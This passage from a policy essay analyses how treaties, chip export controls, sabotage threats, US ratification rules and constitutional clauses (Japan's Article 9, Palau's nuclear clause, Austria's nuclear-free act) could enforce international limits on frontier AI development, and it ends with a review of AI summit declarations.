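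Developers who expected a cap within two years might also use the wait to rush through their largest training runs, especially since the draft would let them keep running models they had already trained. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing to apply the cap provisionally from signature, or by setting a cut-off date for new models. Both would require governments to restrain themselves before the treaty fully bound their rivals, the risk that the entry condition was meant to remove.

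### Trade measures and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. To penalize countries that stayed outside the treaty, it required parties to ban imports of the chemicals from them and, later, exports to them. Countries that met the treaty's standards without joining could get an exemption.

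The entry condition and the trade measures strengthened each other. Suppose a country gains 10 by staying out of the treaty but loses 2 in trade for each major partner that joins. It does better to stay out if four partners have joined, because it loses only 8, but it does better to join once six have, because it would lose 12. Because of the entry condition, countries that made up much of the market had already joined when the trade measures began. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these measures helped bring in countries that might otherwise have stayed out. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer countries meet the costs, and eventually every UN member joined.

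The protocol is an imperfect model for an AI treaty because it had other advantages. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and some came to support the limits. No government feared that a rival would gain a military advantage from having more refrigerants. Trade penalties that could outweigh the cost of replacing a chemical might be far too small to deter a government that fears losing an AI race.

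Countries could still influence AI companies by restricting market access, even if those companies' governments stayed outside the treaty. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to shut out AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a more coordinated version by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in which countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would join EU members in requiring testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets.

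If a developer defied the rule, regulators in those countries would have to refuse popular products, and businesses there would lose access to them. The rule would also have little effect on models that companies kept in-house, and a government that valued a model for military use might compensate its developer for lost sales.

### Control of chips, and a share of the benefits

Chips offer more direct pressure, because few companies can make the advanced ones that frontier training needs. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would normally forbid selling AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to any country outside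 the treaty. The Dutch, American and Taiwanese governments would have to enforce this ban, and Taiwan's role would need a separate arrangement because Beijing claims the island.

Miotti stresses that Western countries and like-minded democracies control this supply chain, which suggests that they could put pressure on China from outside. Scher and colleagues instead want China inside the treaty from the start. They point out that China has its own emerging supply chain, and estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, condemned attempts by "certain major Powers" to keep their technological lead through monopoly, and a group that denied China chips might also confirm that suspicion. Chip controls would probably work well against a small country that refused to join, less well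 against China, and worst against the United States, which leads in designing the chips.

The same controls would create new difficulties between parties to the treaty. Sales of chips between them would normally go ahead, but sales of equipment for making AI chips would need the council's consensus, because a factory lasts much longer than the chips it makes. China and the United States could therefore each veto sales of ASML's machines to the other's AI chip factories, so both would have to let a rival restrain one of their most important industries.

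This leverage may also shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of about 4 × 10²² FLOP could match one that takes 10²⁴ today. Miotti warns that the resources needed could become too small to monitor within a few years, and sees this as a reason to act quickly. The trend also gives reason to doubt that denying chips could sustain a treaty for decades, unless the restrictions on research succeeded too.

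Parties could also reward membership. Under the draft, only members could own large clusters, and the treaty could go further by denying outsiders remote access to chips and models. The reward has to be something members can withhold, because a country benefits from a safer world whether or not it joins.

For many countries, the value of this offer would depend on whether they trusted the supplier. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its best models worldwide with almost no warning. After that, a government might prefer chips on its own territory to a promise of remote access. Chips would be a more dependable reward, but the country would still have useful hardware if it later decided to cheat.

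### Leaving the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 international inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The NPT requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

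That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice period ten years earlier. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge did not stop the programme.

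The rewards arguably achieved more than the sanctions, because the plutonium freeze lasted eight years. The sanctions came after North Korea had shown it had a bomb, and they depended on other countries to keep enforcing them. China, North Korea's main trading partner, could decide how severe the sanctions were in practice. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored breaches.

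The Security Council would be even less useful against the most likely violators of an AI treaty. The United States and China are permanent members, and either could veto sanctions against itself. A violator with a seat on the treaty's governing council could likewise block the removal of its rights under the treaty. Removing rights can work against a smaller state, but only if it values them. In 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's vote in their organisation after investigators blamed its air force for chemical attacks. Losing access to AI chips would be a far heavier penalty.

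Scher and colleagues tried to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit. A state could leave the proposed treaty if extraordinary events threatened its "supreme interests", the same test as in the NPT. But during its 12 months' notice it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, so that it could not leave and then freely use what it had built as a member.

A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine an American president leaving the treaty to win an AI race and then surrendering the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or make chips that stopped working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. They could also place clusters in third countries that could confiscate them.

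These devices would impose the penalty without a vote or a lengthy negotiation. But a hacker who gained control of the switches could disable hospitals and businesses that relied on permitted AI, and a government might use the switches in an unrelated dispute. Secure chips with licence locks would take years to develop, and the locks would not cover older chips unless engineers could modify them.

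### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A state can also threaten to sabotage a forbidden project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt, with methods ranging from secret cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy and think the leading AI powers already face this threat from one another.

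Their theory does not require a treaty, but the threat of sabotage could support one. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and racing alone is worth 4. If successful sabotage cut the racer's payoff to 1, a state would do better to keep the limit when it saw more than a one-in-three chance that its rival's sabotage would succeed. The threat can deter racing even if sabotage might fail, but only if the state believes that its rival would carry it out.

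Scher and colleagues write this threat into their draft as "Protective Actions". Any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could disrupt it with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility without the council's prior permission. Force would be a last resort except in emergencies. The attacker would have to explain its target publicly, stop once the danger had ended, and not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

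The precedents Scher and colleagues give are less reassuring than they seem. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. The sabotage may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed the country's nuclear facilities. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American president would have to think much harder before attacking a Chinese data centre, and Chinese leaders would know this.

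A cyberattack carries less risk of war but makes a poor public threat. The defender can repair the flaw if the attacker reveals how it would break in, but may doubt that the attacker can do anything if it reveals nothing. Fear of attack would also encourage governments to disperse or bury their clusters, which would make inspection harder. Faulty intelligence could lead to an attack on a harmless facility, and the target's government might see it as the start of a wider war.

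The legal basis for an attack is also doubtful. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and its right of self-defence applies "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could emerge so fast that self-defence might have to be pre-emptive. Many governments would reject such a broad reading. The treaty could not take away the rights of a country that never joined, and the Charter overrides any conflicting treaty between UN members.

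### Two-thirds of the Senate

Even an American president who wanted a treaty might be unable to get it through the Senate, where it would need a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if all 100 members attend. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The nuclear test-ban treaty received 48 votes in 1999, and a UN convention on disability rights failed in 2012 despite a majority of 61 to 38. The Senate can approve arms control when enough members of both parties support it, as it did in 2010 with the New START treaty, by 71 votes to 26.

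To ratify an AI treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, senators would have to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres and a Chinese veto over equipment for American factories. Trump, who opposes international limits on AI, would not submit it to them. Other governments can't easily move ahead without the United States. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback in efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, a subject the UN has discussed since 2013.

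A president could avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses of Congress to approve an agreement as ordinary legislation. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way, and in 1972 Congress used a joint resolution to approve a temporary freeze on nuclear missile launchers. An agreement approved this way would still bind the country internationally. But opponents in the Senate can often delay ordinary legislation unless 60 members vote to proceed, so the agreement would probably need support from both parties.

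The Sanders–Casar bill could prepare for such an agreement. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and MeriTalk reports that it would also call for coordinating with allies and using export controls. Congress would still have to approve any agreement reached. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

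The quickest route is an executive agreement that the president makes alone, but a later president can abandon it just as easily. In 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left the resulting deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear commitments. More recently, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, Trump withdrew from a 2021 international deal on a 15% minimum corporate tax as soon as he returned to office. A Chinese leader who dismantled AI computing clusters in return for one president's promise would risk a later president abandoning it.

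Senate approval gives a treaty only limited protection against a president who wants to leave it. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. In 1979 senators challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether a president may do this alone. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, though no court has tested whether such a law is constitutional.

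The domestic laws that implement a treaty may outlast it. Scher and colleagues note that Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, and passed a separate law in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Congress had banned large training runs in the same way, a president who withdrew from an AI treaty would still need Congress to repeal the ban. The president could tell officials to stop enforcing it, but a company that started a forbidden run would risk prosecution under the next president.

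## Whether constitutional limits hold against security demands

A constitutional limit is harder to repeal than a law that implements a treaty. But a government that feels threatened may not need to repeal the limit if judges accept a loose reading of the text or refuse to hear the case. Nobody has yet tested a constitutional limit on frontier AI this way. The closest evidence comes from Japan, Palau and Austria, whose constitutions have restricted war or weapons for decades.

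### Japan's Article 9

American occupation officials drafted Japan's constitution after the Second World War, and it took effect in May 1947. In Article 9, the Japanese people "forever renounce war as a sovereign right of the nation" and give up the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. The article's second paragraph rules out "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential", so a reader in 1947 could reasonably have concluded that Japan would never have an army again.

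Japan began to rebuild its armed forces three years after its 1947 constitution banned them. When the Korean War drew American troops out of the country in 1950, the occupation authorities told the government to set up a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men, which became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Governments since then have argued that Japan kept its right to defend itself, and that the minimum force it needs for defence is not the "war potential" the constitution prohibits. Under this reading, the constitution allows more force when the government thinks Japan's neighbours are more dangerous.

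The main Supreme Court ruling on Article 9 came after protesters entered an American air base near Sunagawa (also spelled Sunakawa), outside Tokyo, in 1957. In March 1959 a Tokyo court acquitted seven of them because it considered the American forces in Japan unconstitutional. The Supreme Court of Japan overturned that decision in December. Its *Judgment upon case of the so-called "Sunakawa Case"* (1959) held that Article 9 restricts only forces under Japan's own command. The judges also declined to review the security treaty with the United States unless it was "obviously unconstitutional and void", because the treaty was highly political and affected the country's existence. They expressly left open whether Japan could have its own forces for self-defence.

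In telegrams described by The Japan Times, the American ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, reported urging the foreign minister to appeal the case directly to the Supreme Court. He also wrote that the chief justice, Kotaro Tanaka, had told him privately that the case would get priority. The telegrams show how exposed a court can be to pressure when an ally's bases depend on its ruling, though they do not prove that this contact changed the result.

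One part of the limit lasted much longer. For decades governments accepted that Article 9 forbade collective self-defence, meaning the use of force to help an ally when Japan itself has not been attacked. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, a group of government lawyers who check bills against the constitution, defended this position. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe wanted to change it, but a formal amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum. In 2013 he appointed a diplomat who favoured the change to head the bureau, and in July 2014 his cabinet adopted a new interpretation. Japan may now use the minimum force necessary if an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival and no other means would work.

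Parliament passed laws to carry out this interpretation in September 2015. Three constitutional scholars, including one invited by Abe's own party, had told a parliamentary commission that the bills were unconstitutional. Citizens sued in courts around the country and lost. The change has affected foreign policy. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi invoked collective defence when discussing a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. ABC Color's *Takaichi busca resolver "lo más rápido posible" la reforma de la Constitución* (2026) reports that the resulting crisis with Beijing was still going on six months later.

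Article 9 probably did more than anything else to keep Japan out of other countries' wars. The Self-Defense Forces have never killed anyone in combat. South Korea, another American ally, sent more than 300,000 soldiers to Vietnam over the course of the war, while Japan sent none. In the 1991 Gulf War, Japan contributed about $13 billion instead of combat troops. In 2004 it sent about 600 soldiers to Iraq for reconstruction, and Dutch and later Australian troops provided much of their security.

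The clause doesn't fully explain Japan's military restraint. Many Japanese voters opposed war for their own reasons, and American protection reduced the need to fight. Japan also kept several limits that were never in the constitution, such as a ceiling on military spending of about 1% of national output, a near-ban on arms exports and a promise not to possess, make or admit nuclear weapons. Those limits also lasted for decades and have also weakened. UA.News' *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules* reports that new rules in April 2026 allowed exports of lethal weapons. The government also plans an exception that would let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency, according to Kyodo News reporting cited in Global Times' *LDP floats nuclear-powered submarine plan* (2026).

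Article 9 has done little to limit the size or equipment of Japan's armed forces. Military spending reached $62.2 billion in 2025, or 1.4% of GDP, the highest share since 1958 according to Asia-Pacific Defence Reporter. Report's *Japan's coalition opens talks on constitutional status of armed forces* (2026) lists fifth-generation fighters, two large ships that Japan is adapting to carry jets, and mobile missiles with a range of up to 1,000 kilometres. The current five-year defence plan costs 43 trillion yen. In December 2026 the government was considering up to 70 trillion yen for the next one, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen*.

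The defence ministry wants to spend some of that money on AI for command systems, where it would analyse large amounts of data to help identify targets, according to Xinhua's *Japan's defense ministry to request record-high budget for FY2027* (2026). Article 9 is unlikely to prevent this, because once courts and voters accept the forces as defensive, the government can describe almost any technology the forces use as defensive too.

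The wording of Article 9 still has not changed. Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party won 316 of the 465 lower-house seats in February 2026, more than the two-thirds an amendment needs there, but her coalition has no majority in the upper house. The coalition parties also disagree about what to change. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the Liberal Democrats would keep Article 9 and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, while the Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban on war potential. Takaichi wants a proposal in sight by her party's convention in February 2027.

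Sakaiya (2026) observes in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that voters broadly support the military build-up but do not share the ruling party's view that Article 9 needs amending. This makes sense if reinterpretation already gives the government most of what it wants. A supermajority rule protects a clause's wording much better than its meaning. An AI clause that banned "uncontrolled" or "offensive" systems could likewise remain unamended for 80 years while government lawyers decided that each new system was controlled and defensive.

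### Palau's nuclear clause

Palau's constitution set a more precise rule, and judges enforced it. Palau, a Pacific island country with fewer than 11,000 registered voters in 1987, was a United Nations trust territory under American administration when an elected convention drafted the constitution in 1979. The draft banned the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Palau, along with nuclear power plants and their waste, unless three-fourths of voters approved in a referendum on that specific question. A second clause applied the same three-fourths rule to any treaty that authorised such weapons.

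The United States objected before the text was final. *Communication from Ms. Anne E. Simon, Staff Attorney, Center for Constitutional Rights* (Simon, 1986) reproduces a later court ruling that describes the dispute. An American ambassador warned the convention by cable that the ban might stop US warships and aircraft from crossing Palau. The delegates kept the ban and added the clause on treaties. Voters approved the constitution by 92%, but the legislature cancelled the result and a commission rewrote the text to allow transit. Only 31% voted for the new version. In July 1980, voters approved the original wording by 78%.

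This history mattered when Palau negotiated a Compact of Free Association with the United States. The compact would end American administration but leave the United States responsible for Palau's defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Palau Shifts Nuclear Stand* (1987) put the economic aid offered at nearly $1 billion. Under the 1986 version, the United States promised not to use, test or store nuclear weapons in Palau, but it could operate nuclear-powered ships and ships able to carry nuclear weapons there without saying whether any weapons were on board.

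In February 1986, 72.19% of voters approved the compact. President Lazarus Salii certified the result, and a group of citizens sued. In September, Palau's highest court ruled the compact invalid. It held that carrying a nuclear missile through Palau's waters was both "use" and "storage", and that running a ship on nuclear power was also "use", so the compact needed 75% approval. The government had asked for a pragmatic reading, but the judges refused because voters had so clearly rejected a text that allowed transit. They also accepted that the citizens could sue, because their own right to vote on the question was at stake.

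The government kept asking the voters.

| Date | Question | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | Compact | 62%; 53% on a separate nuclear question | Below 75% |
| September 1984 | Compact | 67% | Below 75% |
| February 1986 | Compact | 72% | Below 75%; court rules compact invalid |
| December 1986 | Compact | 66% | Below 75% |
| June 1987 | Compact | 68% | Below 75% |
| 4 August 1987 | Amendment to lower the threshold | 73% | Court later voids it |
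| 21 August 1987 | Compact | 73% | Fails with the amendment |
| February 1990 | Compact | 61% | Below 75% |
| November 1992 | Amendment to lower the threshold | 62% | Stands |
| November 1993 | Compact | 68% | Approved |

The first amendment failed because the legislature had not passed the bill behind it by the required three-fourths, according to Surf Wiki. In September 1987, while a group of women defending the clause were challenging the August votes in court, gunmen killed the father of a lawyer on their side and someone firebombed the home of one of the women. The group withdrew the case and filed it again the next year. Observers at one of the repeat votes wrote in Cultural Survival that every voter they spoke to had felt great pressure. By the 1990s, opponents argued that repeating the vote was itself coercive. One of them, Isabella Sumang, asked in WISE International's *Palau* whether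 a choice was still free after the sixth referendum.

The deadlock ended because amending Palau's constitution was easier than meeting its requirement for approving a nuclear agreement. Approval needed 75% of the vote, but an amendment needed only a simple majority nationwide and in three-quarters of the states. In 1992 voters amended the constitution to exempt the compact from the 75% requirement. The requirement stayed in place for other agreements and still appears in the text published as Constitute's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*. An AI clause with a high threshold for exceptions could be bypassed in the same way unless amending the clause is at least as hard.

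The nuclear clause delayed the compact for more than ten years after the first vote. When the compact took effect in October 1994, the United States had already removed short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships under the initiatives of 1991, so Palau's permission mattered much less. The clause also had a limit that no voting threshold could have fixed, because ships generally have a right of innocent passage through another country's waters under international law. The court said its ruling did not affect any passage rights the Americans already had.

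### Austria's nuclear-free act

Austria has kept its limit without any such struggle. In November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary law the following month. In 1999 parliament passed a constitutional act for a nuclear-free Austria. The act forbids making, storing, transporting, testing or using nuclear weapons in the country. It also bans nuclear power stations and, with some exceptions, the transport of nuclear material for them.

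Nobody can show that the weapons ban prevented anything, since Austria was not trying to acquire nuclear weapons and had already promised not to in the State Treaty of 1955 and again in the NPT. The ban on power stations is more restrictive, because a future government facing high energy prices might want to build one and would need a two-thirds majority to change the rule. But the ordinary law had already kept Zwentendorf closed for two decades. The act also could not stop the Czech Republic from starting a nuclear power station at Temelín, near the Austrian border, in 2000.

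A constitutional ban on superintelligence in a country with no frontier developer would be much like Austria's ban on nuclear weapons. It could become useful later. If Austria joined NATO and an ally wanted to station nuclear weapons there, the government would have to change the constitution first. A country that had banned large training runs would likewise have to amend its constitution before accepting a foreign company's offer to build a data centre for them. But years of compliance before that point would be little evidence of how the ban would hold up under pressure.

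### How courts avoid security cases

The Japanese court's reasoning in the Sunagawa case resembles what American lawyers call the political question doctrine, under which judges decline to decide disputes that belong to elected politicians. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the US Supreme Court listed signs of such a dispute, including a lack of workable legal standards for resolving it. A reluctant judge could easily cite that lack of standards to dismiss a case about a clause requiring AI to serve the public, but not one about a numerical limit on training.

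Many other cases fail for lack of standing. A claimant usually has to show that the government's action harms her personally, which is difficult when the action affects everyone equally. In 1973 a Japanese district court declared the Self-Defense Forces unconstitutional in a case brought by Naganuma residents against a missile base in a protected forest. The Supreme Court ended the case in 1982 without ruling on the forces, because new flood defences had resolved the residents' practical complaint about losing the trees. In 2008 the Nagoya High Court found that Japanese flights carrying foreign troops to Baghdad violated Article 9, but it dismissed the claim because the flights had not infringed the claimants' own rights, and the flights continued until December of that year.

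Governments can also withhold the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a military aircraft asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that the report would reveal secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described faulty maintenance and contained little that looked secret. A claimant challenging a military AI project would probably need its training records, and officials would have a stronger argument for keeping those records secret than they had in *Reynolds*.

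Even when judges hear a security case, they may defer to the government's account of the danger. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army's claims of disloyalty. The Court did not disown the decision until 2018, too late to help the people the army had detained. Judges have some reason to defer, since they know less than generals about military threats and could do great harm by guessing wrong. The gap in expertise would be at least as wide with AI, because the people who built a model would have much of the best information about it.

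### Where courts have stopped governments

Judges usually defer to the government on security, but they sometimes rule against it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers at the front. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

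The companies had advantages that a challenger to an AI programme might lack. Truman had announced the seizure publicly, the companies owned the property he took, and Congress had considered and rejected such a seizure power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress and strongest when Congress has authorised the action. *Youngstown* would therefore help a company whose data centre a president seized without legal authority, but it would do little to stop a president from renting the same data centre with money from Congress.

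German judges have also enforced parliament's right to approve military action. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the government needs parliament's consent before it sends armed forces into action. The government did not ask for it in 2003, when German soldiers flew on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war. German law lets a parliamentary group defend parliament's rights in court, so the opposition Free Democrats sued the government. They won in 2008, five years after the flights.

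The judges in Palau, the United States and Germany had to decide whether the right people had given permission, not whether nuclear ships, a steel strike or surveillance flights were dangerous. Courts can answer that question without military expertise, which suggests that an AI limit would be safer as a required vote than as a ban on "dangerous" systems. But a required vote restrains a government only if enough voters or legislators are willing to vote no.

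### Chile and the brain-scanning headset

A constitutional rule on technology can work quickly when national security is not involved. In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and that the legislature protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment is a general statement of purpose, not much more precise than the clause proposed in Greece.

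Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an Insight headset, which records electrical signals from the brain, from the American company Emotiv. Under his free licence, Emotiv stored his recordings on its own servers and he could not export them. He complained that the company was putting his brain data at risk and keeping it for research. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used the data only in anonymised form. An appeals court rejected his claim, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for him unanimously. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told Chilean health and customs authorities to assess the device.

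The ruling came less than two years after the amendment, before the legislature had passed a detailed law on brain data. The judges also relied on existing rules about research and consent, so the amendment was not the only reason Girardi won. He knew what device he had bought, could describe what happened to his data, and was suing a foreign company that mattered little to the Chilean state. If the army had been collecting brain signals from its pilots, they might not have known, and the government would have had a reason to resist a court order.

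### Which constitutional rights make a difference

Individual cases like these can mislead because people write more about dramatic wins and defeats than about rules that had no effect. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg's *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) looks for a general pattern by comparing the rights in 194 countries' constitutions over several decades with measures of how governments behaved, adjusting for differences such as wealth and democracy. It also draws on survey experiments and case studies from countries including Colombia, Poland and Russia.

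Constitutional protection made more difference for rights that people exercise through organisations than for rights they exercise alone. Chilton and Versteeg found that governments tended to respect religious freedom, trade unions and political parties more where the constitution protected them. They found no such general improvement for free speech or for bans on torture, and constitutional rights to education or health care did not lead governments to spend more on them. They attribute the difference to the members, money and lawyers that churches, unions and parties already have, which they can use to make a violation politically damaging for the government. People at risk of torture rarely have an organisation behind them. Even the stronger rights mostly just slowed a determined government down, so Chilton and Versteeg compare them to speed bumps.

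These are correlations, and governments may write down rights they already meant to respect, just as they sign treaties they already meant to keep. The study also covers individual and group rights rather than limits on weapons, but its explanation fits the weapons cases fairly well. In Palau, traditional chiefs and women's groups kept returning to court. In Japan, the Buddhist-backed party Komeito, long the Liberal Democrats' coalition partner, bargained for tighter conditions on the 2014 reinterpretation of Article 9. The Japan News' *Japanese Constitutional Revision Debate Expected to be Revived* (2026) describes Komeito as deeply cautious about amending the article. Komeito left the government in October 2025, and the party that replaced it wants to delete half of Article 9.

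A limit on frontier AI would have little natural support. If it prevented a catastrophe, everyone would benefit, but most people would never know. The limit would burden developers, chip makers and defence ministries, which already have lawyers and lobbyists to oppose it. Unions and professional associations might defend a clause that protected their members' jobs, but they would have less reason to care about a military training run that threatened no jobs. Opposition parties are more likely to defend the limit because they gain from exposing a government's breach, unless they expect to take over the programme themselves.

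### What this means for a secret state AI programme

In all of these security cases, the challengers knew what the government was doing. If a state trained a frontier model in secret, potential challengers would not know. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a law that let American intelligence agencies intercept messages between the United States and foreigners abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, because they could not show that anyone had intercepted their messages.

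A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about a different programme, which collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. One was an order to the phone company Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now prove that the order affected it. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. By then the programme had been running for more than 13 years, and the case depended on a leak for which Snowden faced criminal charges.

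Control over public money offers less protection than it seems to. The US constitution requires the government to publish regular accounts of its spending. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer used this clause to demand the Central Intelligence Agency's budget, and the Supreme Court dismissed his claim by five votes to four because he had no more at stake than any other citizen. During the Second World War, Congress approved about $2 billion for the atomic bomb, though most members did not know what the money was for.

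An AI clause that let any resident sue would solve Richardson's problem, but residents can't challenge a training run they have never heard of. The German approach is more promising. A constitution could require a cross-party committee with security clearance to approve any state training run above a set size, give its members access to the sites and accounts, and let a minority of them go to a closed court. The minority would know about the programme and have a right of its own to defend, and the judges would only have to decide whether the vote took place. A government could still hide a project from the committee or understate its size, but it would have to persuade its own officials and contractors to break an explicit constitutional rule, which would give each of them a reason to refuse or to tell the committee.

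Speed would remain a problem. Palau's clause held for more than ten years and Japan's ban on collective self-defence for several decades, but a training run can finish in a few months. The German court ruled on the flights over Turkey five years after they took place. If a court ruled that late on a model, it would have to order the deletion of something the military already relied on, and take the government's word that no copy remained. The court would therefore need the power to suspend a run as soon as a committee member complained, before hearing the full case. Ministers would warn that every week of suspension helped a rival.

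## Whether declarations on AI have changed what states do

A court can order a government to suspend a training run, but nobody can order it to keep a non-binding declaration, so the fairest way to judge a declaration is by what its signatories did afterwards. Declarations on AI have altered incentives if states then spend, build, restrict exports, inspect or deploy differently from what their earlier interests would predict.

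To judge whether a declaration changed what a state does, we first have to predict what the state would do without it, because otherwise almost any later event can pass for a result. Based on its interests alone, the United States would spend heavily on frontier AI, let its companies train larger models, keep the best chips from China, refuse foreign inspectors and adopt AI in its armed forces. China would do much the same, with its own chips where it could. Countries without a frontier developer would ask for safety rules that mostly bind others, and for a share of the benefits. If a state signs a declaration and still behaves this way, or had already decided to do what it promised, the declaration has probably not changed much.

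Smaller changes also count. Funding a new testing institute is a much smaller step than cancelling a military project, but it is a bigger step than agreeing to hold another summit, because the government spends money and may get to examine private models before their release.

### The declarations so far

Governments have made most of these promises at two series of summits. One deals with AI in general and began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The other, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in February 2023.

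| Declaration | Signatories | US and China | What was promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Both | To use military AI responsibly and keep discussing it | A second summit |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | To identify the risks of frontier AI together and support shared research | New safety institutes and an international scientific report |
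| US declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 states by late 2024 | US only | Legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, and the ability to switch off a faulty system | Meetings of the endorsing states |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | US only | More detailed principles on human control and responsibility | A UN General Assembly resolution on military AI that December |
| Biden–Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | The two presidents | Both | To keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No joint means of checking |
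| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | China only | Open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI | The New Delhi summit |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 states | Neither | Human accountability, clear chains of command, some openness about oversight | No agreed limit on any weapon |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Both | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Plans for another summit, in Switzerland |
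| Finnish-Norwegian call, New York, September 2026 | 22 leaders | Neither | Support for testing, shared incident reports and a possible international institution | Support from the UN Secretary-General |

Most of the declarations that both the United States and China have joined required little of either. The Bletchley signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they set no limit on building them. As the summits on military AI moved from a general appeal to detailed principles, China did not join the text in Seoul, and the United States did not join the one in A Coruña. The added detail may not be the reason, however, since the American government changed between those two summits.

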